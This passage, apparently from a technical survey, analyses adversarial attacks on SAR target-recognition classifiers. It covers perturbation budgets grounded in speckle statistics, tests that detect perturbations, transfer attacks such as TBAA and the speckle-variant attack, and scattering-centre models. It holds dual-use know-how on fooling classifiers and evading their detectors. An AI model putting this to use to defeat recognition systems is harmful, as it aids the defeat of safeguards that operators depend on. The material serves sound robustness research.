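With amplitudes scaled from 0 to 1, the additive budget of 0.06 that Wan and colleagues used is a much larger relative change on dark ground than on a bright scatterer. Single-look ground with a mean amplitude of 0.05 has a speckle standard deviation of 0.026, so a shift of 0.06 is 120% of the mean, or about 2.3 standard deviations. On a scatterer of amplitude 0.8, the same shift is 7.5% of the amplitude.

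Such a shift severely distorts the statistics of the ground. If an attack raises every background pixel by 0.06, the mean intensity quadruples, and the relative spread of single-look ground shrinks to that of ground averaged over about four looks. If the attack lowers every pixel by 0.06, 68% of them become zero, because an amplitude cannot be negative. A sign-based attack such as FGSM raises some pixels and lowers others. If the signs are split evenly, about a third of the background becomes exactly zero, which almost never happens under the Rayleigh law.

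### Fresh speckle exceeds a tight norm

The same budget also rules out harmless changes. In a single-look image of a uniform scene, each pixel's intensity has mean R and variance R². The difference between a pixel's intensities in two such images with independent speckle therefore has mean zero and variance 2R². Its root-mean-square value is √2 · R, or 141% of the mean intensity, although the scene has not changed. Averaging L looks for each image reduces this to √(2/L) · R, which is still 71% of the mean intensity for four looks.

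For ground with a mean amplitude of 0.05, about one pixel in ten differs in amplitude by more than 0.06 between the two images. For brighter ground with a mean of 0.2, about two thirds do. A single such pixel breaks a limit on the largest change. On dark ground, a budget of 0.06 therefore rules out a second pass over the same field, yet still lets an attacker destroy the speckle distribution.

### What published attacks limit

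A literature search found no attack on SAR images whose limit is multiplicative or distributional. Among the closest work, Wan and colleagues multiply speckle into the image only while they compute gradients, and their last step clips the total change to an additive 0.06. *SRAW-Attack* limits how far points may move, but not how far intensities may depart from the speckle law.

In *A Tunable Despeckling Neural Network Stabilized via Diffusion Equation*, Ran, Guo and colleagues (2024) attack networks that remove speckle. They model speckle as multiplicative noise, but their attacks add a perturbation and cap its Euclidean length or its largest value, so the speckle model doesn't affect which perturbations are allowed.

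*Light-ResKAN* (2026) tests robustness to random multiplicative Gamma noise, at three strengths and on three SAR datasets, but without an attacker. Under the paper's printed density, two of the parameter settings (shape 1 with rate 0.5, and shape 0.5 with rate 2) have means of 2 and 0.25. Unless the software renormalises the result, this noise changes the scene's brightness as well as its grain.

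The three constraints below are therefore derivations from the speckle model, not established methods, and there are no success rates to report for them.

### A bound on the log-ratio

The simplest repair is to limit the factor by which each amplitude changes:

|log(A′ᵢ / Aᵢ)| ≤ τ for every pixel i

Here A is the original amplitude, A′ is the perturbed one, and the logarithm is natural. This bound is as easy to enforce as an additive one, because the attacker can take the logarithm of the image and clip the perturbation there. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), a method for training SAR classifiers on simulated images, already takes the logarithm of images. Anyone who runs a standard norm-limited attack on images in that form is applying a log-ratio bound, perhaps without intending to.

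The bound shifts the allowed change from dark pixels to bright ones. With τ = 0.072, a scatterer of 0.8 can still rise by 0.06, but a background pixel of 0.05 can rise by less than 0.004. Restoring the background pixel's former rise of 0.06 would require τ = 0.79, which would let the scatterer reach 1.76, far beyond the top of the scale. Most of the allowed change is therefore on the brightest parts of the vehicle, where speckle justifies it least.

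The log-ratio bound corrects the imbalance between dark and bright pixels, but it still compares every pixel with its original, so it excludes fresh speckle. The ratio of two independent single-look intensities exceeds a value r with probability 1/(1 + r). If the limit lets each amplitude at most double or halve, 40% of the pixels in a harmless second image break it. To keep 99% of them within the limit, it would have to allow a factor of 14 in amplitude.

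### A bound on likelihood or distribution

To admit fresh speckle, a limit has to stop comparing pixels with their originals and ask instead how probable the new values are. For single-look intensities with known reflectivity and independent pixels, the log-likelihood of the perturbed image is

log p(I′) = −Σᵢ (log Rᵢ + I′ᵢ/Rᵢ)

A lower limit on the likelihood works badly because the exponential density is highest at zero, which makes a completely black image the most likely one. A two-sided limit, which requires the likelihood to be close to its usual value, excludes the black image. But for a single look it constrains only the average of I′/R, which can be the same for very different images.

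A stronger version compares whole distributions. The tester divides each pixel by its reflectivity, fits a Gamma law to the results and measures how far the fit lies from the expected one:

D(Gamma(L, L) ‖ Gamma(L̂, β̂)) ≤ τ

D is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the log-ratio of the first density to the second, averaged under the first. Each Gamma law lists its shape and then its rate, and hats mark fitted values. Fresh speckle passes, apart from sampling error.

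Nascimento, Cintra and Frery (2012), in *Hypothesis Testing in Speckled Data with Stochastic Distances*, offer a way to choose the threshold. They fit distributions to two image regions of m and n pixels, compute a distance between the fits and, for the Kullback–Leibler distance, multiply it by 2mn/(m + n). When the regions share one distribution and the samples are large, the result follows a chi-square distribution. Suppose an attacker multiplies the intensities of 1,000 independent single-look pixels by exp(0.1), a rise of about 10%, and the tester has an untouched patch of the same ground and size. The statistic is then about 5.0, above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one free parameter. Nascimento and colleagues recommend the triangular distance for testing, out of the eight they compared, but the Kullback–Leibler distance has the advantage here of adding up over independent pixels.

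The tester must estimate the mean from pixels outside the perturbed patch. *$\gamma$-Bridge* (2026) notes, in deriving a despeckling method, that a Gamma variable multiplied by a positive constant is still a Gamma variable, with only its rate changed. If the tester fits the rate freely and tests only whether the data follow a Gamma distribution, an attacker can double the brightness of the whole background without affecting the result.

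A limit on the fitted number of looks would block one plausible attack, which changes the strength of the speckle while keeping the mean fixed. *Soft Segmented Randomization* reports that clutter varies less in simulated images than in measured ones, and that a network trained on the simulated images might overfit to their clutter. A classifier that overfits in this way could react to a change in speckle strength alone.

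A histogram does not record where each pixel is, however. An attacker can sort the background pixels by brightness, so that one side of the image is bright and the other dark, without changing the histogram. Every test of the pooled pixels' distribution therefore gives the same result as before.

### A test on the ratio image

Researchers who build speckle filters also have no clean image to compare with, so they divide the observed image by the filtered one and look for leftover structure. Gomez, Ospina and Frery (2017) quantified this inspection in *Unassisted Quantitative Evaluation Of Despeckling Filters*. If the filter were perfect, the ratio image would contain only independent Gamma values with mean 1 and a shape parameter equal to the number of looks.

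Their measure combines two checks. The first tests whether, on patches without texture, the ratio image has a mean close to 1 and the same equivalent number of looks (the squared mean divided by the variance) as the original image. The second tests for spatial structure. Gomez and colleagues reduce the ratio image to eight grey levels and compute its homogeneity, a statistic that is high when neighbouring pixels have similar levels. They then shuffle the pixels 100 times and recompute it for each copy. Shuffling makes no difference to pure speckle but destroys any pattern, so a difference in homogeneity between the unshuffled ratio image and the shuffled copies indicates structure.

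Gomez and colleagues simulated a scene whose reflectivity varied randomly from pixel to pixel and divided it by a smooth estimate that ignored the variation. The ratio had a sample variance of 2.12, compared with 0.80 for the pure speckle, and the first check can catch this excess. An attacker who multiplies pixels by strongly varying factors would leave a similar excess. In another simulation the estimate missed a slow wave, and they argue that detecting it requires the spatial check.

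To turn the idea into a limit on an attack, let rᵢ = I′ᵢ / R̂ᵢ, where R̂ is the reflectivity estimated from the original image. Besides keeping the mean and variance of r near 1 and 1/L, the attacker must satisfy

|C(k) − C₀(k)| ≤ τ, where C(k) = L · average of (rᵢ − 1)(rᵢ₊ₖ − 1)

for each small displacement k. C₀(k) is the correlation that the sensor itself produces. For independent pixels it would be zero, and comparing the image with shuffled copies assumes exactly that.

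Real speckle pixels are not independent, because the processor correlates neighbouring ones. With the zero-padding used for MSTAR, the intensities of adjacent speckle pixels would have a correlation of about 0.17 without the window, and the window raises it. An untouched image would therefore fail a shuffling test. An attacker who drew every pixel independently from the correct Gamma law would pass that test, but the image would have a grain that the radar cannot produce. A usable test has to compare the image with speckle simulated through the same processor or with clean ground from the same sensor.

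The estimate R̂ is a second weak point. A defender normally has only the perturbed image, so a filter may absorb a smooth change in brightness into R̂ and leave no trace of it in the ratio. The filter may also be open to attack. Ran and colleagues show that small perturbations make despeckling networks produce high-frequency oscillations, but report that these attacks have little effect on traditional filters, including the block-matching method BM3D. *Adversarial Attack Priors-Based Nondivergence Diffusion Equation Model for SAR Speckle Removal* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses prior knowledge of possible perturbations to smooth uniform or heavily corrupted areas more strongly than edges. A ratio test benefits more from a filter that resists attack than from one that scores slightly better on clean images.

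Where it works, the spatial check catches patterns that satisfy every pixelwise limit. Liu, Li and colleagues design their attack in the frequency domain, partly to make the perturbation less perceptible. Suppose an attack of that general type modulated background intensity by 10% along a single spatial frequency. No single pixel would look unusual, but in the Fourier transform of an 88 × 88 ratio image with independent pixels, the power at that frequency would be about 19 times the average noise level. The highest of the several thousand noise values would typically be only 8 or 9 times the average. The tester could therefore find the pattern without knowing its frequency in advance.

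### Small costs add up over pixels

As the stripe example shows, an attacker can keep every pixel well within its natural range and still produce an image that speckle would almost never produce, because the evidence from separate pixels adds up.

Return to the attacker who multiplies single-look intensities by exp(s). The relative entropy between the original exponential law and the scaled one is

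D = s − 1 + exp(−s) ≈ s²/2

For s = 0.1 this is 0.0048 nats a pixel, or 0.0052 with the two laws exchanged. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.) Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, relate D to a detector's error rates. If α is the false-alarm rate and β the miss rate, even the best test has α + β ≥ 1 − √(D/2). For one pixel the bound is 0.95, so the test can do only slightly better than guessing.

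Relative entropy is additive over independent pixels. Over 1,000 of them, the cost is about 4.8 nats, and the bound on errors becomes vacuous. A detector that knows the reflectivity and the pattern of changes sᵢ can compute

Λ = Σᵢ [ (I′ᵢ/Rᵢ)(1 − exp(−sᵢ)) − sᵢ ]

and raise an alarm when Λ is large. With 5% false alarms, it would catch the scaling about 93% of the time. Because of the zero-padding, an 88 × 88 MSTAR patch holds at most about 3,400 independent values, and the background alone holds fewer. That is still enough to expose a 10% change to someone who knows where to look. More looks make matters worse for the attacker, since the cost per pixel grows in proportion to L.

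Bash and colleagues derived their result for covert radio, where a sender hides a signal in Gaussian noise. The number of bits that the sender can hide grows only as the square root of the number of transmitted symbols, so the power per symbol has to fall as the message gets longer. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, prove the same scaling for a broad class of channels with discrete symbols. An attacker on SAR images faces a related constraint. To guarantee α + β ≥ 0.9 against a detector that knows the pattern, it is enough that

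Σᵢ sᵢ² ≤ 0.04

If 1,000 pixels change equally, this limit allows each a 0.6% change in intensity, compared with the 10% that seemed harmless when pixels were considered one at a time. Speckle statistics therefore support the Euclidean norm conventionally used in attacks on photographs, but applied to the logarithm of the image and with a threshold that researchers can justify.

How well a real detector performs depends heavily on what it knows about the pattern. In Bash and colleagues' scheme, sender and receiver share a secret codebook, and the observer knows only how they constructed it. Suppose the attacker multiplies each intensity by exp(0.1) or exp(−0.1) and the detector treats each sign as a coin toss. The KL divergence between clean and attacked images then falls to roughly 0.00006 nats a pixel, or 0.06 nats over 1,000 pixels. The attacker's signs, however, follow the gradient of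 a network, and a defender who owns the victim network can compute a similar gradient and use it to guess the pattern. The guess will be worse for a transfer attack built on a surrogate the defender doesn't know.

The table shows the constraints applied to 1,000 independent background pixels with a mean amplitude of 0.05. The tester takes the reflectivity from the original image and holds it fixed. The last column refers only to correlation between neighbouring pixels.

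| Change to the background | Additive limit 0.06 | Log-ratio limit 0.1 | Gamma law, mean fixed | Ratio-image correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh speckle | Breaks | Breaks | Passes | Passes |
| Same pixels sorted by brightness | Breaks | Breaks | Passes | Breaks |
| All intensities times exp(0.1) | Passes | Passes | Usually breaks | Passes |
| Intensities times exp(±0.1) in a checkerboard | Passes | Passes | Usually passes | Usually passes |

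The checkerboard passes because it raises the variance of the ratio only from 1 to about 1.03 and shifts the correlation between neighbours by 0.01, and both changes are well within sampling error. A detector given the pattern would still gain about 5 nats from it.

An attacker can also exploit speckle by simulating, say, 100 realistic speckle patterns for the background and submitting the image on which the victim's loss is highest. That image can be at most 100 times as probable under this procedure as under ordinary speckle, so even a detector that knows the procedure gains at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, of evidence from the whole image, however many pixels it has. The change would nevertheless be enormous under any pixel norm. It is debatable whether this counts as an attack, because a classifier that fails on a realistic speckle pattern would also fail on some genuine images, so the result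 concerns ordinary reliability as much as security.

### Vehicles are not fully developed speckle

Everything so far assumes fully developed speckle, with many comparable scatterers in each cell. The bright points of a vehicle don't meet that condition, and *Regression Model for Speckled Data with Extremely Variability* (2024) notes that intensities over urban areas seldom follow the Gamma law. This affects all three constraints. *Guided patch-wise nonlocal SAR despeckling* (2018) notes that even an ideal filter yields a ratio image of independent speckle only where the speckle is fully developed.

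Nascimento and colleagues use a more flexible distribution, G⁰, which lets the reflectivity vary within a region and has an extra roughness parameter α (not the false-alarm rate above). Values of α nearer zero mean heavier tails. In fits to an airborne image of the Munich area, α was between −15.7 and −11.3 for pasture, −9.3 for forest, and between −1.1 and −0.4 for urban areas. Two of the three urban fits have an infinite mean.

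The distribution fits the urban pixels well, but a limit based on it would restrict very little. With single-look speckle and the most extreme urban roughness value, about 9% of pixels would have more than 100 times the median intensity. An attacker could therefore add a bright point almost anywhere and stay consistent with the distribution. The distribution also describes intensities across many pixels without specifying where the bright ones lie, and a classifier has to recognise a vehicle by the positions of its few bright points.

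A bright point is better modelled as a steady reflector plus speckle, which weakens the case against additive budgets. Suppose a reflector of amplitude 0.8 shares its cell with speckle as strong as that of the surrounding ground. The pixel's amplitude then varies between speckle draws with a standard deviation of about 0.04. A shift of 0.06 is 1.5 standard deviations on the bright point and 2.3 on the ground, a much smaller disparity than the relative changes of 7.5% and 120%. A log-ratio limit equal to one standard deviation of single-look speckle (τ = 0.64) would let the same pixel rise from 0.8 to 1.5, an increase of about 18 of its own standard deviations. On the vehicle, the multiplicative limit is therefore less realistic than the additive one.

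A consistent rule would scale the permitted change in each cell to that cell's expected fluctuation. This requires knowing how much of the cell's return is steady. That cannot be determined pixel by pixel from a single image, though repeated passes from slightly different angles could give an estimate. Even then, the rule would treat the pixels of a bright point separately and ignore the side lobes that link them.

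The practical course is to apply speckle limits to the background and a different rule to the vehicle. This restricts the attacker substantially if SAR classifiers rely on background clutter as heavily as *SRAW-Attack* claims. It also requires a reliable boundary between the two regions. *SRAW-Attack* draws a similar boundary with a coarse grid, and concedes that its method works best when target and background are easy to separate. Side lobes and speckle overlap along the edge of the vehicle, and neither rule fits those pixels well.

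## Attacks that redraw speckle while searching for a perturbation

Two published attacks on SAR classifiers use speckle to find a perturbation but not to limit its size. Both are designed to improve transfer, since perturbations built on one network often fail on another. Their designers attribute part of that failure to speckle, so they give the image a new speckle pattern before computing a gradient.

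### Why speckle might spoil a transfer attack

Wan and colleagues argue that speckle gives a network many high-dimensional features, which are less robust than the target's features. If the surrogate model has overfitted to the speckle features, an attacker who follows its gradient puts part of the perturbation into details that another network may ignore.

Let n be the speckle pattern in an image and g(n) the surrogate's gradient on that image. The gradient then splits into two parts:

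g(n) = ḡ + e(n)

Here ḡ is the average gradient over many speckle patterns on the same ground, and e(n) is the remainder, which depends on the pattern. The hypothesis is that ḡ resembles the gradients of other networks and e(n) does not. Averaging over m independent patterns leaves ḡ unchanged and shrinks the typical size of e(n) by a factor of √m.

The hypothesis could fail even if the gradient varies strongly with the speckle. Networks trained on the same images may respond similarly to a given speckle pattern. If so, e(n) would also transfer between them, and averaging would discard something useful.

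*SAR-AE-SFP* (2024), an attack that alters the scattering parameters of a vehicle, suggests that complex networks overfit to background speckle and that a change in contrast between vehicle and background therefore fools them more easily. In this account, overfitting in the victim network helps the attacker, whereas in Wan and colleagues' account, overfitting in the surrogate hinders the attacker. Both effects could be real, but an explanation that fits both stronger and weaker attacks needs a direct test, and *SAR-AE-SFP* describes its own support as indirect.

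### The speckle-variant attack

The earlier of the two attacks comes from Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Speckle-Variant Attack*. It repeats four steps:

1. Filter the current image to estimate the reflectivity without speckle.
2. Rebuild the image by putting a new speckle pattern on that estimate.
3. Compute the surrogate's gradient on the rebuilt image.
4. Update the perturbation, but only inside the target region.

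A simple version of this search is

δₜ₊₁ = Clip[ δₜ + α · M ⊙ sign(∇J(R̂ₜ ⊙ nₜ, y)) ]

where R̂ₜ is the filtered image, nₜ the new speckle, and M a mask that is 1 on the vehicle and 0 elsewhere.

The mask makes some physical sense, since an attacker can alter a vehicle more easily than the field around it. But it puts the whole perturbation on the vehicle, where the speckle model is least accurate, and multiplying the vehicle's bright points by new speckle produces variation that a second radar pass would not. *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lists the speckle-variant attack among local perturbations and the attack of Wan and colleagues among global ones.

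*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack more simply, as one that suppresses speckle and perturbs robust features. It groups the attack with a method by Chen and colleagues that masks the image at random to suppress speckle. Random masking requires no model of speckle, so realistic speckle may not be necessary for better transfer.

### The attack of Wan and colleagues, step by step

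Wan and colleagues call their attack TBAA, short for transfer-based black-box attack algorithm. It runs for ten iterations with a budget of 0.06, so each iteration can move a pixel by 0.006. One iteration goes as follows:

1. The optimiser, which combines two existing methods called AdaBelief and Nesterov, keeps running averages of past gradients and of how far new gradients depart from them. It uses these to take a trial step ahead.
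2. With probability 0.5, the attack applies a Lee filter to the trial image and multiplies the result by random noise. Otherwise it leaves the trial image alone.
3. It computes the loss and its gradient. If there are several surrogates, it first combines their raw class scores in a weighted sum.
4. It mixes the new gradient with accumulated past gradients, an operation called quasi-hyperbolic momentum, and moves each pixel of the adversarial image by 0.006 according to the sign of the result.

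The Lee filter replaces each pixel x with x̄ + b(x − x̄), where x̄ is the local mean. The weight b is near 0 where speckle alone can explain the local variation and near 1 around strong structure. The filter therefore smooths the ground and leaves the vehicle's bright points mostly unchanged.

On average, five of the ten gradients come from images with redrawn speckle. A pixel changes by the full 0.06 only if all ten signs agree. If the signs were random, it would typically change by √10 × 0.006, or about 0.019. Redrawing the speckle can therefore make steps partly cancel where the gradient's sign depends on the speckle, while they add up where the sign is stable.

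The Lee filter may also help TBAA by smoothing the perturbation, which could be useful even if the attack added no new noise. In the printed algorithm, the gradient passes back through the filter, which on uniform ground spreads each pixel's gradient over its neighbours. Lemeire and colleagues describe another SAR transfer attack that smooths gradients deliberately, using a Gaussian kernel to extract low-frequency features.

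### How the noise is drawn

Wan and colleagues model the image as single-look intensity, the product of a fixed radar cross-section and speckle drawn from a truncated exponential distribution. They don't say whether their MSTAR arrays hold intensities or amplitudes, and MSTAR classifiers usually receive amplitudes. For an amplitude image, the correct multiplier would be the square root of an exponential variable and would have a standard deviation of 0.52 times its mean.

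Multiplying amplitudes by the exponential variable itself nearly doubles that relative spread, to 1. Squaring the result gives intensities whose variance is five times their squared mean, equivalent to 0.2 looks. Fully developed speckle in a real single-look image has one look, so this noise would be much stronger than any the radar produces over uniform ground.

The printed formula raises another difficulty. It multiplies the filtered image by

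e^(−z) / (1 − e^(−a)), with z > 0

This expression is the probability density of a truncated exponential distribution at z, where a is the truncation point, not a random draw from that distribution. Wan and colleagues do not give the value of a or explain how they draw z.

If z itself follows the truncated exponential law, the multiplier is uniformly distributed. For large a it lies between 0 and 1, so it halves the mean brightness. Its relative spread is then 0.58, close to the 0.52 of amplitude speckle, but its distribution has the wrong shape because it never exceeds twice its mean, whereas about 4% of Rayleigh amplitudes do. The multiplier preserves the mean brightness only if a = ln 3, or about 1.10, which gives a relative spread of only 0.29.

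The software may draw the noise correctly despite the formula. The measured success rates hold either way, because they depend only on the victim models' outputs for the final images. The explanation for those rates is in doubt, however, because a multiplier with the wrong strength or shape can still diversify the surrogate's inputs without imitating speckle.

### Transfer between networks

With AlexNet as the surrogate, TBAA fooled A-ConvNet, a network designed for SAR, 64.0% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the momentum baseline MI-FGSM and 36.0% for the best of the other attacks. This is one of the larger gains in the study. With the same surrogate, success against InceptionV3 rose only from 5.0% to 14.5%.

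TBAA raised the average success rate across the nine victim networks from 16.9% to 36.4% with AlexNet as the surrogate, and from 45.6% to 63.0% with VGGNet16. The old attack with VGGNet16 was more effective than TBAA with AlexNet. When Wan and colleagues used nine networks as surrogates and tested on the tenth, TBAA succeeded between 62.0% and 92.0% of the time.

These comparisons change the optimiser and the speckle step together. Wan and colleagues' ablation adds the components one at a time, so it gives a better idea of what each contributes. It covers MSTAR and FUSAR-Ship, a set of ship images from the Gaofen-3 satellite. The averages below use ten victim networks for MSTAR and five for FUSAR-Ship, with all the other networks as surrogates in each case.

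| Attack | Mean success on MSTAR | Mean success on FUSAR-Ship |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.4% | 45.7% |
| With quasi-hyperbolic momentum | 65.8% | 59.3% |
| With the AdaBelief and Nesterov optimiser as well | 71.9% | 64.5% |
| With the speckle step as well (TBAA) | 77.2% | 74.0% |

On MSTAR, the speckle step accounts for 5.3 of the 22.8 points gained. Its contribution ranges from 1.7 points on MobileNet to 10.4 on VGGNet16. On FUSAR-Ship, it adds 9.5 points on average, but more than half of that comes from AlexNet. The FUSAR-Ship test set has only 86 images, and the networks classify about 70% of them correctly, so one image changes the result by nearly two points. One FUSAR-Ship baseline entry is listed as 38.0% in the ablation but 48.0% in the main comparison. With the higher value, the baseline average would be 47.7%.

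The attack draws random noise, but the tables give only one success rate per case, with no spread over repeated runs, so the smaller differences between rates may not be reliable.

Wan and colleagues always added the speckle step last and never tested it alone, so if its benefit overlaps with the optimiser's, the ablation understates what the step could do by itself. DI-FGSM, an attack designed for optical images that applies random transformations to the input, averaged 61.5% on the same MSTAR test, 7.1 points above MI-FGSM. That gain is similar in size to the speckle step's, though the two start from different baselines.

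The optimiser's contribution is also hard to interpret. With the published momentum coefficient of 0.999, the accumulated gradient after ten iterations is only about 1% as large as one normalised gradient. The current gradient then determines almost every step, so the optimiser, which is credited with 11.4 points on MSTAR, would contribute very little momentum. The experiments may have used other settings, or the gain may come from weakening the momentum that MI-FGSM normally uses. The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 that mix the old gradients with the new one are also swapped between the text and the pseudocode.

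Wan and colleagues isolated the speckle step better in a separate experiment, where they varied the probability of applying it from 0 to 1 and kept the rest of TBAA the same. As the probability rose, the attack succeeded less often on the surrogates and more often on unseen victim models. This is what one would expect if the step reduces overfitting to the surrogate, and it is the study's best evidence that the step helps.

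Any transformation that makes the search depend less on one exact image could have the same effect, so the effect is not evidence that speckle caused the overfitting. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could compare the full step with Lee filtering alone, with correctly drawn amplitude speckle, and with non-speckle noise of equal variance. If the attack using correctly drawn speckle transferred best at equal strength, that would support the speckle hypothesis.

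### The perturbation is still additive

TBAA uses the redrawn speckle only to compute a gradient. The victim model receives x + δ, the original image with its original speckle plus a perturbation of at most 0.06 per pixel. The algorithm clips the total change to that limit, although its ten steps of 0.006 can add up to no more than 0.06.

The victim classifiers were never tested on the redrawn images, so the success rates aren't evidence that they fail on plausible new speckle. The transfer test also gives the victim the perturbed array exactly as the attacker made it, so it doesn't measure whether the perturbation would still work after a second radar pass or a speckle filter. Searching over several speckle patterns might make the perturbation more durable.

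Wan and colleagues measure stealth by SSIM. TBAA averages 0.9750, compared with 0.9638 for MI-FGSM and a negligibly lower 0.9745 for an attack based on a generative network. Its advantage over MI-FGSM may come from steps that cancel each other, leaving many pixels changed by less than the full budget. These high scores seem at odds with *SRAW-Attack*, which argues that effective attacks on SAR images rely on stronger, more perceptible perturbations because the images are sparse in information. Lemeire and colleagues also point out that a high SSIM does not guarantee physical realism.

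### Perturbing the target, the shadow or the background

*Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that perturbations of the background transferred well, though one might expect the opposite if features tied to speckle transferred badly. The study, from Korea University, divides each MSTAR image into target, shadow and "speckle", its term for the background region rather than the noise itself.

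They used existing segmentation masks called SARBake, with VGG16 as the surrogate and seven other convolutional networks as victims. They attacked with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner method, capping the change per pixel at 8/255, or about 0.031, for FGSM and PGD. For each class they selected 100 adversarial examples that had fooled the surrogate and counted how many also fooled each victim. The averages over the four attacks and seven victims were:

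| Region perturbed | Transfer success |
|---|---|
| Background ("speckle") | 33.32% |
| Shadow | 8.64% |
| Target | 4.88% |

The averages combine attacks with very different results. For FGSM and PGD, perturbing the whole image gave transfer rates about 61 percentage points higher than perturbing only the target, compared with a difference of about 2 points for the other two attacks. Together, these figures imply a whole-image success rate of about 36.5%, so the background alone produced roughly nine tenths of the effect.

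Kim and colleagues conclude that attacks on the target overfit to the surrogate because the target holds the most information about the class. In one example, perturbing the whole image made both VGG16 and AlexNet label a 2S1 as a T62. When they perturbed only the target, VGG16 still chose T62, with confidence 0.58, but AlexNet recognised the 2S1 with confidence 1.0.

Region size offers a simpler explanation. The background covers most of the image, so an equal limit on every pixel allows it a larger total perturbation. If the target covers 5% of the image and the background 85%, the same change per pixel makes the background perturbation about four times as long, in Euclidean terms, as the target perturbation. Kim and colleagues report no correction for this. A fairer comparison would perturb equal numbers of pixels in each region, or limit the perturbation in each region to the same Euclidean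 length.

They also found that perturbing the target and shadow together transfers better than perturbing the target alone, but the combined region has more pixels, so its size may contribute to the difference. The same additive change is also far larger relative to the dark shadow than to the bright parts of the vehicle.

The result can still be compatible with the hypothesis of Wan and colleagues. Their hypothesis is about how the gradient depends on an accidental speckle pattern, whereas Kim and colleagues measure where a perturbation has the most effect. Networks could share a sensitivity to the background's brightness or texture without sharing a response to its exact speckle. But a high transfer rate from the background is not evidence of overfitting to speckle, and it suggests that the speckle-variant attack transfers much less well because it perturbs only the vehicle.

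### Surrogates trained on the victim's data

The surrogates and victims in these MSTAR experiments were trained on the same dataset. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), whose first author also led the speckle-variant work, object in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* that a real attacker would rarely have the victim's measured images. They train the surrogate on simulated images from SAMPLE, a dataset that pairs simulated and measured images, and attack victims trained on the measured ones. With a budget of 16/255 (about 0.063), the best average success rate against eleven victims fell from roughly 80% to 40%.

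Redrawing speckle could correct only a small part of the mismatch between simulated and measured images, which also differ because the electromagnetic calculations are approximate and the processing differs. The high transfer rates from the background may be especially fragile, since networks trained on the same images can learn the same accidental properties of the clutter, and a surrogate trained on simulated clutter might not learn them.

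Peng and colleagues' newer method, the transferability estimation attack, changes the surrogate's architecture to try to close the gap, rather than redrawing speckle. The surrogate's gradients should then align better with those of a victim trained on measured data. The attacker has no measured images to check this on, so they use a copy of the simulated data with added Gaussian noise, a simple substitute that Peng and colleagues found effective. Another recent approach, which Ruan and colleagues include in their survey, mixes images and smooths gradients, and neither method depends on the statistics of speckle.

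## The case for limits drawn from radar scattering

Limits based on speckle work well for open ground but poorly for vehicles, because a few strong reflectors produce most of a vehicle's echo. A limit based on radar scattering starts from those reflectors instead. A perturbation is admissible if objects on the ground could have produced it, even if it is bright and plainly visible. The perturbation budget is then a number of objects rather than a change in grey levels.

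This suits an attacker who can reach the scene but not the victim's computer, which *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* describes as the more practical case. Lemeire and colleagues point out that people find SAR images hard to interpret, so the victim probably relies on software, and the attacker has less reason to hide the change than someone who alters a photograph.

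### The attributed scattering centre model

The usual way to describe such objects comes from Potter and Moses (1997), in *Attributed scattering centers for SAR ATR*. At high frequencies, returns from isolated scattering centres such as corners and flat plates dominate the echo of a man-made object. A short list of centres, each with a few physical attributes, can therefore represent the whole object. In the version that Peng and colleagues use, one centre contributes

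E(f, φ) = A · (i f/f_c)^α · exp[−i(4πf/c)(x cos φ + y sin φ)] · sinc[(2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ̄)] · exp(−2πfγ sin φ)

at frequency f and viewing angle φ. Here f_c is the radar's centre frequency and sinc(u) is sin(u)/u. The echo of the object is the sum of these terms over all its centres.

The amplitude A sets the strength of the return. The position (x in range, y in cross-range) affects only the phase, which changes with frequency and angle at a rate that depends on the position. Focusing turns that rate back into a location in the image.

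The length L and the orientation φ̄ describe extended objects, such as a long edge or the fold between two plates. These return the strongest signal when the radar views them broadside, at φ = φ̄. The signal weakens on either side, faster for longer objects. At 9.6 GHz, the response of a centre one metre long drops to zero at 0.9° from broadside. A centre with L = 0 behaves as a point, and its response depends mildly on angle through γ.

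The exponent α describes how the return changes with frequency, which depends on the shape of the reflecting surfaces. Together, α and L identify the type of object:

| α | Localised (L = 0) | Distributed (L > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trihedral (three plates meeting in a corner) | Dihedral (two plates meeting in a fold) |
| 0.5 | Top hat (a cylinder standing on a plate) | Cylinder |
| 0 | Sphere | Edge seen broadside |
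| −0.5 | None | Edge diffraction |
| −1 | Corner diffraction | None |

These labels are less informative in an MSTAR image than they appear. The bandwidth is only 6% of the centre frequency, so changing α from 0 to 1 alters the response by at most 3% anywhere in the band. A sphere and a trihedral of equal amplitude therefore give nearly the same amplitude image. Peng and colleagues tried each of the five values of α, and their attack's success rate did not change.

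*GTD-based Scattering Models for Bistatic SAR*, by Rigling and Moses, extended the model to radars whose transmitter and receiver are in different places, and modelled six shapes in three dimensions. The modelled responses compared favourably with validated high-frequency simulations. This is good evidence that the model roughly predicts the response of a known simple shape, but it does not show whether every set of parameters corresponds to a shape.

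### How a scatterer appears in the image

A point scatterer has nearly the same strength at every sampled frequency and angle. The inverse Fourier transform of its samples is a main lobe centred on the scatterer, with side lobes along the range and cross-range axes. Peng and colleagues use a window that holds the side lobes 35 dB below the peak, at about 1.8% of its amplitude. With their sampling, if the peak falls exactly on a pixel, the next pixel along either axis has about 65% of the peak's amplitude and the one after that about 11%. A distributed scatterer stretches the main lobe across range.

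Changing each pixel independently usually breaks this pattern, because part of the change falls at frequencies the processor has set to zero. Raising a single pixel of the complex image puts 56% of the added energy at those frequencies.

Most attacks edit the amplitude image, where that test does not apply directly because taking the amplitude spreads energy over all spatial frequencies. Counting the free numbers still rules out most changes. The 85 × 85 complex samples contain 14,450 real numbers, while the padded image has 16,384 amplitudes. The processor can therefore form only a thin subset of all possible amplitude images, and changing every pixel separately will almost always produce an image outside it. If the change is small, the difference may be too small to detect. By comparison, three scattering centres with seven parameters each have only 21 free numbers.

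### The scattering-model-guided attack of 2022

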